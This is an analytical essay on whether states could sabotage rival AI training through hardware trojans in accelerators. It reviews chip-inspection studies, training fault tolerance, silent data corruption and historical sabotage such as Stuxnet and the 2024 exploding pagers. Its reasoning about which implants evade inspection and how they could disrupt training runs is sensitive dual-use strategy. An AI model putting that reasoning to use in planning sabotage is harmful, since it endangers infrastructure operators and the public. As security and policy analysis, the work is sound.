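In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014), which extended work first presented in 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed an extremely stealthy kind of hardware trojan and assumed that a microscope would not reveal it. At the time, nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed that an electron microscope could reveal this kind of trojan, at least on a chip they had made for the purpose. In May 2016, a University of Michigan team presented a real chip in which it had deliberately built a backdoor. Until then, according to *Communications of the ACM*, the danger had been theoretical.

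These demonstrations established that trojans are possible. They also show that expert judgements about what is undetectable may quickly turn out to be wrong. State A's implant would have to evade the inspection methods that exist when A plants it and any that state B might acquire over the next several years.

In the most informative public test of inspection, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four manufactured chips with their design files. Each chip came from a different generation, which the industry labels in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Each contained hundreds of thousands of cells, the small standard circuits from which designers build larger ones.

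The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so they altered the design files instead. Moos, who had designed the chips, made ten small changes to each file so that it no longer matched the chip. The other researchers didn't know what the changes were or where to look. They took thousands of electron microscope images of the chips' lowest layers, and their software compared each cell in the images with the cell specified at that position in the design file.

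| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes, which affected about one cell in 85,000. It also raised 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to check by eye. All three misses and most of the false alarms came from the newest chip, partly because of dirt. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on a chip this small. The researchers hoped that cleaner rooms, better microscopes and machine learning would help.

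In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images with new software and found all 40 changes, including the three missed earlier, with fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But they also found that some possible changes can't be seen in images of this kind, and they expect this problem to get worse as chips shrink. A chip designer can avoid most of the danger by leaving out the parts that are hardest to check. In their test, doing so worsened area, speed or power by less than 0.05%.

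The new analysis is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep an implant secret for years, because B can store its images and some spare chips from each delivery, then search them again whenever somebody invents a better method. B could find an implant in three years that it missed this year, without collecting any new evidence. The 90% annual chance of staying secret in the earlier example was invented, and these studies don't provide a measured figure to replace it.

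Still, A has a large advantage that the tests leave out. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the design file was honest and that the inspectors had a copy. A Chinese company that buys American accelerators doesn't receive the chip's full layout. If somebody tampered with the design before it was finished, the chip will match the file, and comparing them won't reveal the tampering. The method is much better suited to an American designer checking a foreign foundry than to a foreign buyer checking an American designer.

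### AI-assisted inspection

Some newer detectors look for trojans in design code, before there is a chip to photograph. *TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) uses graph neural networks, a type of AI suited to data about connected things, to recognise suspicious designs. The detector found 92.3% of the trojans in the researchers' own dataset, and 98.66% of its alarms were correct.

Those are good results, but the second figure depends on how common trojans are. If half the designs in the test contained one, the detector must have raised a false alarm on about 1.25% of the clean designs. At that rate, if only one real design in 1,000 contains a trojan, about 7% of the alarms will be correct. That may be acceptable to a company that can afford to investigate them. Such a tool could be useful for checking circuit blocks licensed from other firms, but it can't help a buyer who has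 the chip without the code.

A contest described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* used technology closer to that in current accelerators. Four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre chip against three experts trying to insert trojans. Even the best-defended layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit. But the contest took place entirely before manufacture, so it shows that trojans are hard to prevent but doesn't show that a finished one would escape notice.

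Today's leading accelerators come from chip generations labelled 3 to 5 nanometres, and none of these studies inspected a finished chip that advanced. The trend from 90 to 28 nanometres suggests that inspecting one would be harder, though a government could afford much better microscopes than a university.

### Working on command

A needs the implant to work only when A chooses, and on enough chips to matter. The Michigan researchers could test the backdoor on their own chip as often as they liked, whereas A could safely test only on copies of B's chips.

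Tests on copies can make A overconfident that the implant will work in B's data centre. Suppose A triggers the implant on 1,000 chips in a laboratory and it works every time. A can then be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.3%. But suppose A's engineers also think there is a 25% chance that something about B's data centre, such as a software change or a precaution they don't know about, would defeat every implant at once. The overall chance of success is then about 75%, and testing another million copies in the same laboratory won't raise it. In the earlier example, B gave up its project only if it put the chance of successful sabotage above 80%, so B would carry on even if it knew everything A knew about the implant.

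B's data centre would probably differ from the copy, if only because its engineers keep changing it. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that the Chinese company's engineers stopped training jobs 9,582 times in three months to adjust code or data. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days. Wan and colleagues warn that small tests miss some errors in new code because they don't reproduce real conditions.

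In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) measured how long the American company Meta took to restart training after a failure. The results varied, and they would have liked to repeat the largest experiments, but these used too many resources. This is evidence about training software rather than implants. Still, A should be cautious about predicting what will happen on machines it has never seen, since Meta can't fully test a restart even on machines it owns.

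If B cut its data centre off from outside networks, the implant might never receive its command, and A might be unable to check that it was still there. Isolation can fail, as it did when Stuxnet reached an isolated plant, and a training run spread over several sites is harder to isolate than one in a single building. But none of the trojan studies above measured how often isolation would defeat an implant, so A would have to guess that rate, which is one of the most important numbers in its plan.

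An implant that needed no command would avoid that problem, but A could no longer choose when to attack. A also couldn't call off the attack if B gave in, so B would have no reason to give in.

A reliable implant must also stay off until A triggers it. If each of 100,000 chips had a one-in-a-million chance per day of malfunctioning because of its implant, one would malfunction about every ten days, or nearly 150 times over four years. Most of these incidents would probably be mistaken for ordinary faults, but each would give B's engineers or the manufacturer a chip to examine.

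### Stopping a training run

Failures are so common in large training runs that companies have to plan for them. The GPUs usually work in step, so if one fails, the rest must stop. To limit the lost work, the system regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model and everything else needed to resume. After a failure, engineers or software replace the faulty machine with a spare, load the last checkpoint and repeat the lost work. Going back to an earlier checkpoint is called a rollback, and engineers also use it when training has gone wrong without stopping.

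Meta's training of Llama 3 is the classic example. It used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and, according to figures that Wan and colleagues cite, suffered a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. That is more than 450 failures, and Meta still finished the model. Several newer systems lose little time to failures, though Meta's older method struggled at about 100,000 GPUs:

| Training system | Failures | Share of time spent on useful work |
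|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs | Frequent, with automatic recovery | Up to 97% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Several hardware interruptions an hour | About 93% |
| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs, older method | One every 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs, newer method | One every 18 minutes | 80% |

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Gemini Team's report on its model, describes how Google's system keeps running when some chips fail. It loses tens of seconds, instead of the ten minutes or more it used to spend waiting for replacements, and then runs at about 97% of full speed until the missing chips return. Meta's newer method is similar. It divides the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model, and if one group fails, the others continue. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a system that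 swaps failed machines for spares in under 40 seconds without ending the job, in tests on up to 512 GPUs.

Sabotage might work by making chips fail more often, an idea that appears in the MAIM paper. With the older Meta method, failures came every 18 minutes and recovery took ten, so only eight minutes in each 18 were useful. If sabotage doubled the failure rate, the next failure would come before the system had recovered from the last one, and training would stop altogether. The newer method loses about three minutes to each failure, so roughly two-thirds of the time would still be useful at the doubled rate.

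B would also remove machines that kept failing. Salpekar and colleagues tested their diagnostic tool by causing about 1,500 failures in jobs that used hundreds of GPUs each. The tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time and included it in a short list of candidates in the other cases. An implant that disrupted a few machines a day would therefore add to a problem B's engineers already handle daily.

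Wan and colleagues decide how many spare machines to keep by assuming that machines fail independently. That is normally true, but it would not be if implants stopped most of the machines at once. At Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, a job on 1,200 servers would lose fewer than three on an average day, and seven spares would be enough on 99% of days. If 60% of the servers contained an implant and all the implants were triggered together, B would need 720 spares.

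Google has more room for error. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine with 9,216 of Google's own AI chips. It can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and still have 1,024 in reserve, which is generous but only 11% of the total.

Even then, B would keep most of its progress, though it would lose computing power, perhaps for a long time. ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint after every training step while adding less than 0.9% to the running time. It stores these copies in the memory and on the disks of other machines in the cluster, which protects against the loss of a few machines but not of the whole cluster. If B also kept a recent copy elsewhere, it could resume training from that copy on any suitable chips it still had.

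### Silent errors

A chip can also keep running while producing wrong results, with no sign to the user. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) calls this silent data corruption. The usual cause is a hidden defect that appears only under certain conditions or after long use. In its first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), Google expected such errors to affect training every week or two. Silent data corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026).

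In Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs, silent errors and other numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of a model's two trillion numbers had suddenly become enormous.

Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) tested how errors like these affect training when nobody catches them. In *LLM-PRISM*, they trained small language models 7,664 times, simulating one lasting hardware fault in each run. Depending on how the computer stored its numbers, between 57% and 76% of the runs produced a model that predicted text about as well as one trained without a fault. The rest crashed or produced a noticeably different result, usually a worse one. Some models that seemed almost normal during training did worse on later tests.

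*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that some errors fade as training continues while others cause lasting damage. Both studies simulated accidental faults in small models. A deliberate attack might do more harm than a random defect, and a model hundreds of times larger might respond differently, so the percentages can't be applied to sabotage of a leading project.

Defences against silent errors are improving quickly, for reasons unrelated to espionage. Xia and colleagues' protection kept training close to normal and increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) watched for suspicious changes to a model and repeated the latest training step when they saw one. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

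Google already does something similar at full scale. While training Gemini 2.5, it repeated about 0.25% of the steps because the results looked suspicious, and 6% of those repeats, or about one in 6,700 of all steps, revealed a real hardware error. Google's system now takes minutes instead of hours to find most machines that develop such errors.

Google's newest training chip, Ironwood, also tests itself and uses idle moments to repeat randomly chosen calculations. Jouppi and colleagues say the repeated calculations have consistently exposed defective chips that every other test had missed. The same checks might catch an implant that corrupted results, but they would not detect one that its owner had not yet activated.

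### What a failure would tell the rival

Suppose B thinks there is a 1% chance that A is sabotaging its training this month, and then finds a silent error. These errors are so common that B would expect to see one in 95% of months without sabotage and perhaps 99% of months with it. Finding one raises B's estimate only to about 1.04%, so even if A did damage the training run, the error gives B almost no evidence of it.

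If thousands of chips stop in the same minute, B has much better evidence of sabotage. If sabotage would cause such a shutdown half the time, and an accident would cause one in only 0.1% of months, B's estimate of the chance of sabotage rises from 1% to about 83%. If such accidents happened in 1% of months, it would rise only to 34%. Innocent faults can affect many machines together, as Meta found when a bug in the built-in software of its storage drives stopped some of them from saving data. B's engineers might reasonably spend the first few days looking for a bad update.

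A visible shutdown is therefore the better signal, but it also helps B the most in finding the implant. Silent errors are better suited to secret sabotage, though A may not know whether they worked. Most faults in the experiments by Tyagi and colleagues did no measurable harm, and A would have no measurements of harm from B's project.

If B discovered that silent errors were deliberate, it might stop trusting every model it had trained on those chips, even the sound ones. But the sabotage could also endanger A, because B might miss the damage and deploy a powerful but faulty system. If A is threatening sabotage because it fears B will lose control of an AI system, it has little reason to make that system less predictable.

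### From a laboratory chip to a data centre

Puschner and colleagues took about 36 hours to image just under one square millimetre of a 28-nanometre chip. The main piece of silicon in a leading AI accelerator covers about 800 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need almost three and a half years to image it, and 20 microscopes would need about two months. Smaller features would require finer images and more time. A rich state could image a few chips this way if it thought the danger was serious.

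Checking the results might be harder than taking the pictures. The software raised a false alarm for about one cell in 4,000 on that chip, a rate that would produce about 245,000 false alarms on a chip with a billion cells. Dorschel and colleagues' new method would reduce that number, but a person would still need to check some of them.

Examining a chip this way destroys it, so B could never check its whole fleet, but it may not need to. An implant that could stop a project would have to be in a large share of B's chips, which makes it easier to find by sampling. If 60% of the chips contain the implant, and an inspection has a 50% chance of spotting it in each of those, B has a 97% chance of finding at least one implant by examining ten chips chosen at random.

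That calculation assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of success. If B's method can't detect this type of implant, it will miss it in all ten chips. Suppose B puts the chance of that at 30%. If B started out 30% sure that A had an implant and found nothing in the ten chips, its estimate would fall to about 12%, which might be low enough for B to stop worrying. If a convincing announcement had already made B 95% sure, the same result would lower its estimate only to about 86%.

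An inspection that found no implants would therefore do little to reassure a state with good reason to believe the threat, and B would probably isolate or replace its chips anyway.

The laboratory tests were also on a far smaller scale than a data centre. Puschner and colleagues searched one chip from each generation, and Tyagi and colleagues trained their models on 16 GPUs. Nobody in these studies triggered a working implant in a data-centre accelerator, let alone in 100,000 at once.

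## Planted sabotage that states kept secret until it took effect

States have planted faulty or booby-trapped equipment in their rivals' projects several times, though no public case involves AI accelerators. The best-known cases are the doctored technology that the United States reportedly fed to the Soviet Union in the 1980s, the malware and tampered parts in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and the pagers and radios that exploded in Lebanon in 2024. There is no public evidence that the saboteurs in any of these cases used the hidden sabotage as a threat before it took effect.

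### Faulty technology for the Soviet Union

The oldest of these cases involved computer chips. The Farewell Dossier listed Western technology that the KGB still wanted to steal. In his account, also titled *The Farewell Dossier*, the American official Gus Weiss recalls proposing to the director of the CIA in January 1982 that the United States supply altered versions of some of this technology, which would look genuine on arrival but fail later. He writes that "contrived computer chips" ended up in Soviet military equipment, that the Soviets installed flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. According to Nextgov's *Tech sabotage during the Cold War* (2004), the Americans designed the chips to pass Soviet acceptance tests and then fail sporadically in service.

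Those chips are the closest known precedent for an implant in an AI accelerator, but neither account says how many there were or what harm they did. They also failed on their own, so the United States couldn't have used them to back a demand.

Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, made a much more famous claim in a 2004 book. He wrote that the CIA had arranged for bugs in stolen pipeline software, and that these caused an explosion in summer 1982 that was visible from space. Some details of the flawed technology had appeared in a trade magazine in 1986 and a book in 1995, but The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage Helped Crush Soviet Economy* says nobody had previously disclosed the pipeline sabotage.

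There are good reasons to doubt it. Weiss, who proposed the programme and thought it a great success, mentions the turbines but no explosion. The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast* quotes Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the region where the explosion probably happened. He knew of only one gas explosion there that year, in April, and said a government commission had blamed it on careless construction. It cut off one city's gas for a day, and workers rebuilt the damaged sections in a day. As a KGB veteran, Pchelintsev has his own reasons to deny an American success. But if he is right about the date, the Americans had about three months from Weiss's proposal to prepare the software, let the KGB steal it and wait for Soviet engineers to install it, which seems too short.

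Weiss says the Soviet Union never detected the programme. He had argued that it would succeed even if a double agent revealed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had stolen. This is an early version of the idea that a state can do damage just by making a rival suspect its own equipment. That idea never got a proper test, because the United States and its allies later expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers, which wrecked the KGB's technology collection in Europe anyway.

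### Malware in Iran's nuclear programme

The evidence on Iran is better, partly because outside engineers have been able to study the malware. *fast16* (2026), by the American security company SentinelOne, describes malware from 2005 that altered the results of engineering calculations without stopping the software. The malware copied itself to other computers in the same facility, so a scientist who repeated a calculation on another machine would probably get the same wrong answer.

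Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that the malware interfered with simulations of nuclear detonations. In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the physicist David Albright says the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium suggest Iran was the target, though he can't exclude North Korea or Syria. Nobody has proved who made the malware. Its name appears in leaked files from the US National Security Agency, with an instruction to operators to ignore it.

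Nobody outside the target knows how much damage fast16 did. Its makers adapted it to as many as ten versions of the simulation software, and they seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the target's scientists may have gone back to the older version when their results looked wrong. If so, the scientists noticed the problem but blamed the software, and the saboteurs adapted fast16 to the version they had gone back to.

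In 2017 someone uploaded a copy to a public malware database, where it attracted almost no attention. A SentinelOne researcher found it in 2019 but couldn't work out what it did until he and a colleague used AI to analyse it. A later search of stored chip images could similarly reveal a hidden implant.

According to Zero Day, the United States and Israel created the Stuxnet malware, and a Dutch agent secretly installed it at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2007. It changed the speed of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing their operators normal readings. Zero Day says it was meant to buy time for negotiations by doing gradual damage that engineers couldn't explain. The malware stayed secret for three years, until it spread to computers outside Natanz and made them crash.

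The usual estimate of the damage comes from international inspectors' reports. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, or about 11.5% of the 8,692 the plant had at its peak. But up to 10% of Iran's centrifuges broke each year anyway, which would be nearly 900 in a plant of that size. Stuxnet may therefore have added roughly one bad year's breakage within a few months. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation for the losses but couldn't rule out a badly made batch. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* also mentions shortages of good parts and possible trouble with the plant's control system.

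Estimates of the delay range from nothing to years. Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, pointed out that Iran's production of enriched uranium had stayed steady. A second report by Albright and colleagues, quoted in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), called the effect significant, but according to a longer quotation in Iran Times, they concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium. At the other extreme, Babel's *The failure of Iran's nuclear program in 2007*, summarising a Dutch newspaper investigation, reports that the attack postponed the programme for years. Babel dates the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges to 2007, which doesn't match the inspectors' figures.

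Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Production rose in the months when the centrifuges were failing, so anyone who looks only at output will see no delay. But the plant produced far less than its designers intended, and it might have produced more without Stuxnet, though how much more is a guess. The same problem would arise with an AI project whose computing power kept growing after an attack, because outsiders wouldn't know how fast it would have grown otherwise.

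The loss also looks larger next to Iran's supply of spare parts. Albright and colleagues thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. Iran had already installed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakage, which left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Stuxnet used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve. An attack that disabled only a small share of a state's AI chips could do similar harm if the state struggled to replace them.

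Iran kept enriching uranium, apart from a short, unexplained halt in November 2010. BASIC's *Latest IAEA assessment of Iran's nuclear program echoes recent Agency reports* describes how Iran replaced the damaged machines, removed the malware and made it harder for similar malware to spread. President Ahmadinejad admitted only that malicious software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

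### Tampered parts and exploding platforms

Saboteurs also tampered with equipment before it reached Iran. After an explosion destroyed 50 centrifuges at Natanz, the head of Iran's atomic agency said in January 2007 that someone had "manipulated" some of the equipment. The Jerusalem Post's *US sabotaging Iran nukes* cites a CBS report that American and allied intelligence services had arranged the sale of flawed components. Albright and colleagues also mention a case in which a foreign intelligence service reportedly sabotaged power units that Iran had bought in Turkey, causing limited damage.

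Iran changed its suppliers of these power units several times to get round trade restrictions, and the changes may have protected it by accident. Stuxnet searched for two makes, so Albright and colleagues thought units from other suppliers might have prevented an attack on parts of the plant.

Iran also began looking for sabotage more systematically. The Jordan Times' *Iran says sabotage prevented at nuclear facility* reports that Iran opened a specialised laboratory to do this. The head of security at Iran's atomic agency said the country had recently stopped several attempts at industrial sabotage, including one at its heavy-water reactor. Iran had earlier claimed to have found tiny timed explosives on centrifuges and disabled them. Outsiders couldn't check these claims, and Iran's government, embarrassed by Stuxnet, had reason to exaggerate its successes.

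The laboratory didn't find everything. An explosion in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, and another attack hit the enrichment plant in April 2021. Israel's former spy chief later all but admitted to both in a television interview. According to the programme, a saboteur had supplied marble centrifuge platforms with explosives inside. In January 2025, according to ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges*, an Iranian vice-president, Mohammad Javad Zarif, confirmed that Iran had bought such a platform. He blamed sanctions, which forced Iran to buy through several dealers instead of directly from a factory. Any one of those dealers might be working for Israel, and a state that has to buy smuggled AI chips takes much the same risk.

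Early accounts of the 2021 attack were different. The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021) reported that explosives had apparently destroyed the plant's main power equipment. Centrifuges have to slow down gradually, so suddenly losing both main and backup power can shake them to pieces.

News reports said the attack would delay the programme by nine months. Iran's atomic chief denied this, and DefenseMirror's *Centrifuge Machines Damaged Following Sabotage of Iranian Nuclear Facility* quotes his promise that the replacements would perform 50% better. Olli Heinonen, a former senior UN nuclear inspector, told The Intercept that if Iran had the parts, it could recover within about six months by installing 1,500 newer machines, each four times as powerful as the old ones. This, he said, would make the plant more efficient.

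Two days after the attack, an Iranian official announced that Iran would respond by enriching uranium to 60%, up from 20% and closer to the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. The attack was not the only cause, since Iran had already begun breaking the limits of its 2015 nuclear agreement after the United States withdrew in 2018, and it may have wanted a better bargaining position.

### Faulty parts for Iran's missiles

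In February 2019, Sanger and Broad reported in *U.S. Revives Secret Program to Sabotage Iranian Missiles* that the Trump administration had accelerated a secret effort to slip faulty parts and materials into Iran's aerospace supply chains. Their sources, current and former American officials, said the effort began under President George W. Bush. Two Iranian satellite launches had just failed. Over the previous 11 years, 67% of Iran's orbital launches had failed, compared with 5% of similar launches worldwide.

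Those figures are suggestive, but they don't show how many failures the parts caused. New space programmes lose many rockets even without sabotage. Sabotage explains about a quarter of the failures if half of Iran's launches would have failed anyway, and more than nine-tenths if Iran would otherwise have matched the worldwide failure rate. Iran's failure rate without sabotage is unknown, but it would probably have been much higher than the worldwide one.

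The failures did not persuade Iran to stop building missiles. The Algemeiner's *Secret US Program Sabotages Iranian Missiles* (2019) reports that President Rouhani promised to "continue our path and our military power". After the story came out, a senior officer in Iran's Revolutionary Guards said Iran had known about the sabotage for years and had taken precautions. Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, quotes him as saying that Iran's claimed hacking of American drones was its answer to the faulty parts. He had an obvious motive to play down the damage, but if he was telling the truth about the date, Iran went on building missiles for years after it learned of the tampering.

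### The pagers and radios of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers used by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at the same time. The next day many of its hand-held radios exploded too. ABC News reports 42 dead and thousands wounded, while the figures in Ynetnews add up to 32 dead. The operation became public as soon as Israel triggered it, and an Israeli intelligence officer later discussed it on American television.

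The pagers are the best evidence that hidden devices can work on command in large numbers, which laboratory tests of chip trojans have not shown. But a pager is a simple device built to receive outside signals, while an AI accelerator sits inside a system that its operator constantly changes and may isolate.

Israel had an obvious reason to give no warning, since people could have thrown their pagers away within minutes and bought new ones cheaply. This was clearly a capability to hide under the tests that Green and Long propose.

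According to Ynetnews, the intelligence officer said that Israel wanted its enemies to feel vulnerable afterwards. Hezbollah's ally Iran began checking electronic devices and restricted them on flights. Shafaq News' *Iranian VP* says the rules exempted mobile phones, but Ynetnews says phones were covered. Israel invaded Lebanon in October, so nobody can separate any deterrent effect of the explosions from the effect of the war.

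### What the targets did after exposure

This table compares the cases. The third column shows the time from the start of each operation to when it became public, though the target may have found out sooner.

| Case | Known damage | Time before public exposure | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored technology for the Soviet Union | Some disrupted factories; pipeline explosion doubtful | About 4 years | No known response |
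| fast16 | Unknown | About 21 years | May have changed software versions |
| Stuxnet | About 1,000 centrifuges | About 3 years | Repaired the plant, removed the malware and continued |
| Attack on Natanz, 2021 | Delay of up to nine months, disputed | Unknown | Enriched to 60% and planned better centrifuges |
| Faulty missile parts | Unknown share of failed launches | At least 10 years | Continued, and says it took precautions |
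| Pagers and radios | 32 to 42 dead, thousands wounded | Unknown | Iran checked and restricted devices |

No target of these operations is known to have given up its project after it understood what had happened. Iran learned to inspect its equipment and kept going, and in 2021 it went further than before. Sabotage could still be useful if the target eventually discovered it. Stuxnet's makers may have thought it worthwhile even if it delayed Iran's expansion by only some months.

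One possible exception is the 2015 agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on its enrichment for several years. If Stuxnet was meant to buy time for talks, it may have contributed. But Iran was also under heavy economic sanctions, and its leaders had much more reason to want those lifted than to fear another computer worm.

These cases are a poor test of whether advance threats work, because the saboteurs made none. Those behind Stuxnet didn't tell Iran what to stop doing or promise that the damage would end if it stopped. The Israeli attack in April 2021 came days after talks began on reviving the 2015 agreement. An Iranian official could reasonably conclude that Israel would sabotage the programme whether or not Iran negotiated. Deterrence requires assuring a rival that it won't be attacked if it complies, and a history of secret sabotage makes that assurance harder to give.

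Israeli and American leaders had said openly for years that they would not let Iran build a nuclear weapon, so Iran knew that they were hostile, capable and willing to act. If states kept their implants secret, MAIM could rely on the same general fear of sabotage, but that fear didn't stop Iran from enriching uranium.

Zero Day says Stuxnet went on harming the programme even after its discovery, because Iranian engineers now suspected sabotage whenever something went wrong. Weiss predicted the same effect for the Soviet Union. The claim is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and suspicious engineers are also more likely to catch the next attempt.

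The publication of fast16 gives some indication of how a third country reacts. Antiy, a Chinese security company, argues in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* that SentinelOne released its analysis in April 2026, at a tense moment between the United States and Iran, to advertise American power. Antiy's evidence is the timing and SentinelOne's close ties to the American government, and neither shows that any official asked for the report. But if someone did want to send a signal, fast16 was a good choice, because it can't run on Windows 7 or later and publishing it gave away nothing that still worked. Mahnken recommends this kind of disclosure. Antiy took the American capability seriously, but it urged China's security industry to stay calm and improve its defences.

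### The operations nobody knows about

Historians can study only the sabotage that came to light, which can mislead them about how often it succeeds. Suppose saboteurs plant 100 devices. The targets find 50 and say nothing, and the saboteurs never trigger another 30. Fifteen cause failures that everyone blames on bad luck, and five cause explosions that make the news. The public would know about only those five and might think that planted sabotage nearly always succeeds, even though only 20 of the 100 devices worked.

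The times in the table have a similar flaw, because the table leaves out devices that a target found early and quietly threw away, as well as devices that are still hidden. The first omission makes secrecy look easier than it is, and the second makes it look harder. Most of the operations in the table stayed out of public view for three years or more, which might encourage a state that needs an implant to stay hidden for the four-year life of a chip, but nobody knows which omission has the larger effect.

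Four of the six cases also probably involve the same country, Iran, which was unusually determined and had to buy much of its equipment through smugglers. A less determined government might have given up, and one with better suppliers might have been harder to sabotage.

Successful deterrence would be the hardest of all to find, because a government that dropped a project for fear that someone had tampered with its equipment would probably say that the project had cost too much.

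## Planted access that rivals were allowed to learn about

In three cases since 2017, a state learned that a rival had planted hostile software in its infrastructure, or had the access to plant it, before the rival used it. These cases are the closest real tests of a threat based on sabotage planted in advance, though they involve software in power grids and other networks, not chips. The United States had the access in the first two cases and China had it in the third.

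### American implants in Russian networks, 2017

On 23 June 2017 The Washington Post reported that President Obama had approved a covert programme to plant cyber weapons in Russia's infrastructure in response to Russian interference in the 2016 American election. According to The Washington Times (2017), the Post cited more than three dozen current and former officials and compared the implants to bombs that the United States could set off remotely. Gizmodo adds that the programme was still in its early stages and had continued under President Trump. A legal review had found that using the implants would be a proportionate response to several kinds of Russian cyberattack, such as one on the next presidential election or on the American power grid.

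Russia therefore learned roughly what the United States was preparing and what might make it act, but not which systems were affected or whether the implants worked. The phrase "early stages" may have led Russia to think that few implants were in place.

The article was probably not meant as a threat. No official made one openly, and the implants were only part of a long account of how the Obama administration handled the interference. Some of the people who spoke to the Post may have cared more about defending or criticising that record than about frightening Moscow. Those who had left office had no say in whether Trump would use the implants.

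Russia remained interested in the American grid. In 2018, The New York Times' *Russian Hackers Appear to Shift Focus to U.S. Power Grid* reported that Russian state hackers seemed far more interested in showing they could disrupt the grid than in that year's midterm elections. The United States was also acting directly against Russia's disinformation and hacking units at the time, which is a simpler explanation for the hackers' lower interest in the elections than any protection from the implants.

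### The Russian power grid, 2019

Two years later, officials described a similar effort as a warning. *U.S. Escalates Online Attacks on Russia's Power Grid* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2019), published in The New York Times on 15 June, reported that the United States had placed computer code inside Russia's grid and other targets. Current and former officials described the effort in interviews over three months. The article calls the incursions a warning to President Putin and a demonstration of the administration's new powers to use cyber weapons. According to Bloomberg News' *U.S. Ramps Up Online Attacks on Russian Power Grid, NYT Says*, the United States had probed the grid since at least 2012, but there was no evidence that it had ever turned off the power.

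Sullivan (2019), in a CNN summary of the *New York Times* report, says the malware was also planted so that the United States could attack if a major conflict broke out. The officials did not publicly identify the power stations or explain how the code worked. GZERO Media (2019) thought the leak was probably intentional and compared the operation to mining a harbour. An intentional leak seems plausible, since officials had spent months describing a secret programme to reporters and had called it a warning.

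President Trump, by contrast, called the article "a virtual act of Treason" and then added that it was not true. These complaints are hard to reconcile, because a false story would not have given away a secret. Two administration officials had told the Times they believed Trump had not heard about the code in any detail. According to *U.S. Escalates Online Attacks on Russia's Power Grid* (2019), Pentagon and intelligence officials hesitated to tell him because he might countermand the operation or discuss it with foreign officials. In 2017 he had mentioned a sensitive operation in Syria to the Russian foreign minister.

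Russian leaders probably believed that the code existed, since governments routinely deny such things. They had less reason to believe that Trump had decided when to use it, if he knew about it at all. A nervous Russian general might have concluded, more frighteningly, that American commanders could act without asking Trump. In either case, the leak revealed more about American capabilities than about American intentions.

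There is little sign that Russia changed course. Five days after the article appeared, CERT-EU's *US & Russia mutually targeting their power grids* (2019), a memo from the European Union's computer emergency team, noted a separate report that a Russian group was probing American and Asian grids. Russia also continued to spy on a large scale, and in 2020 it hacked several American government departments through SolarWinds, a software supplier.

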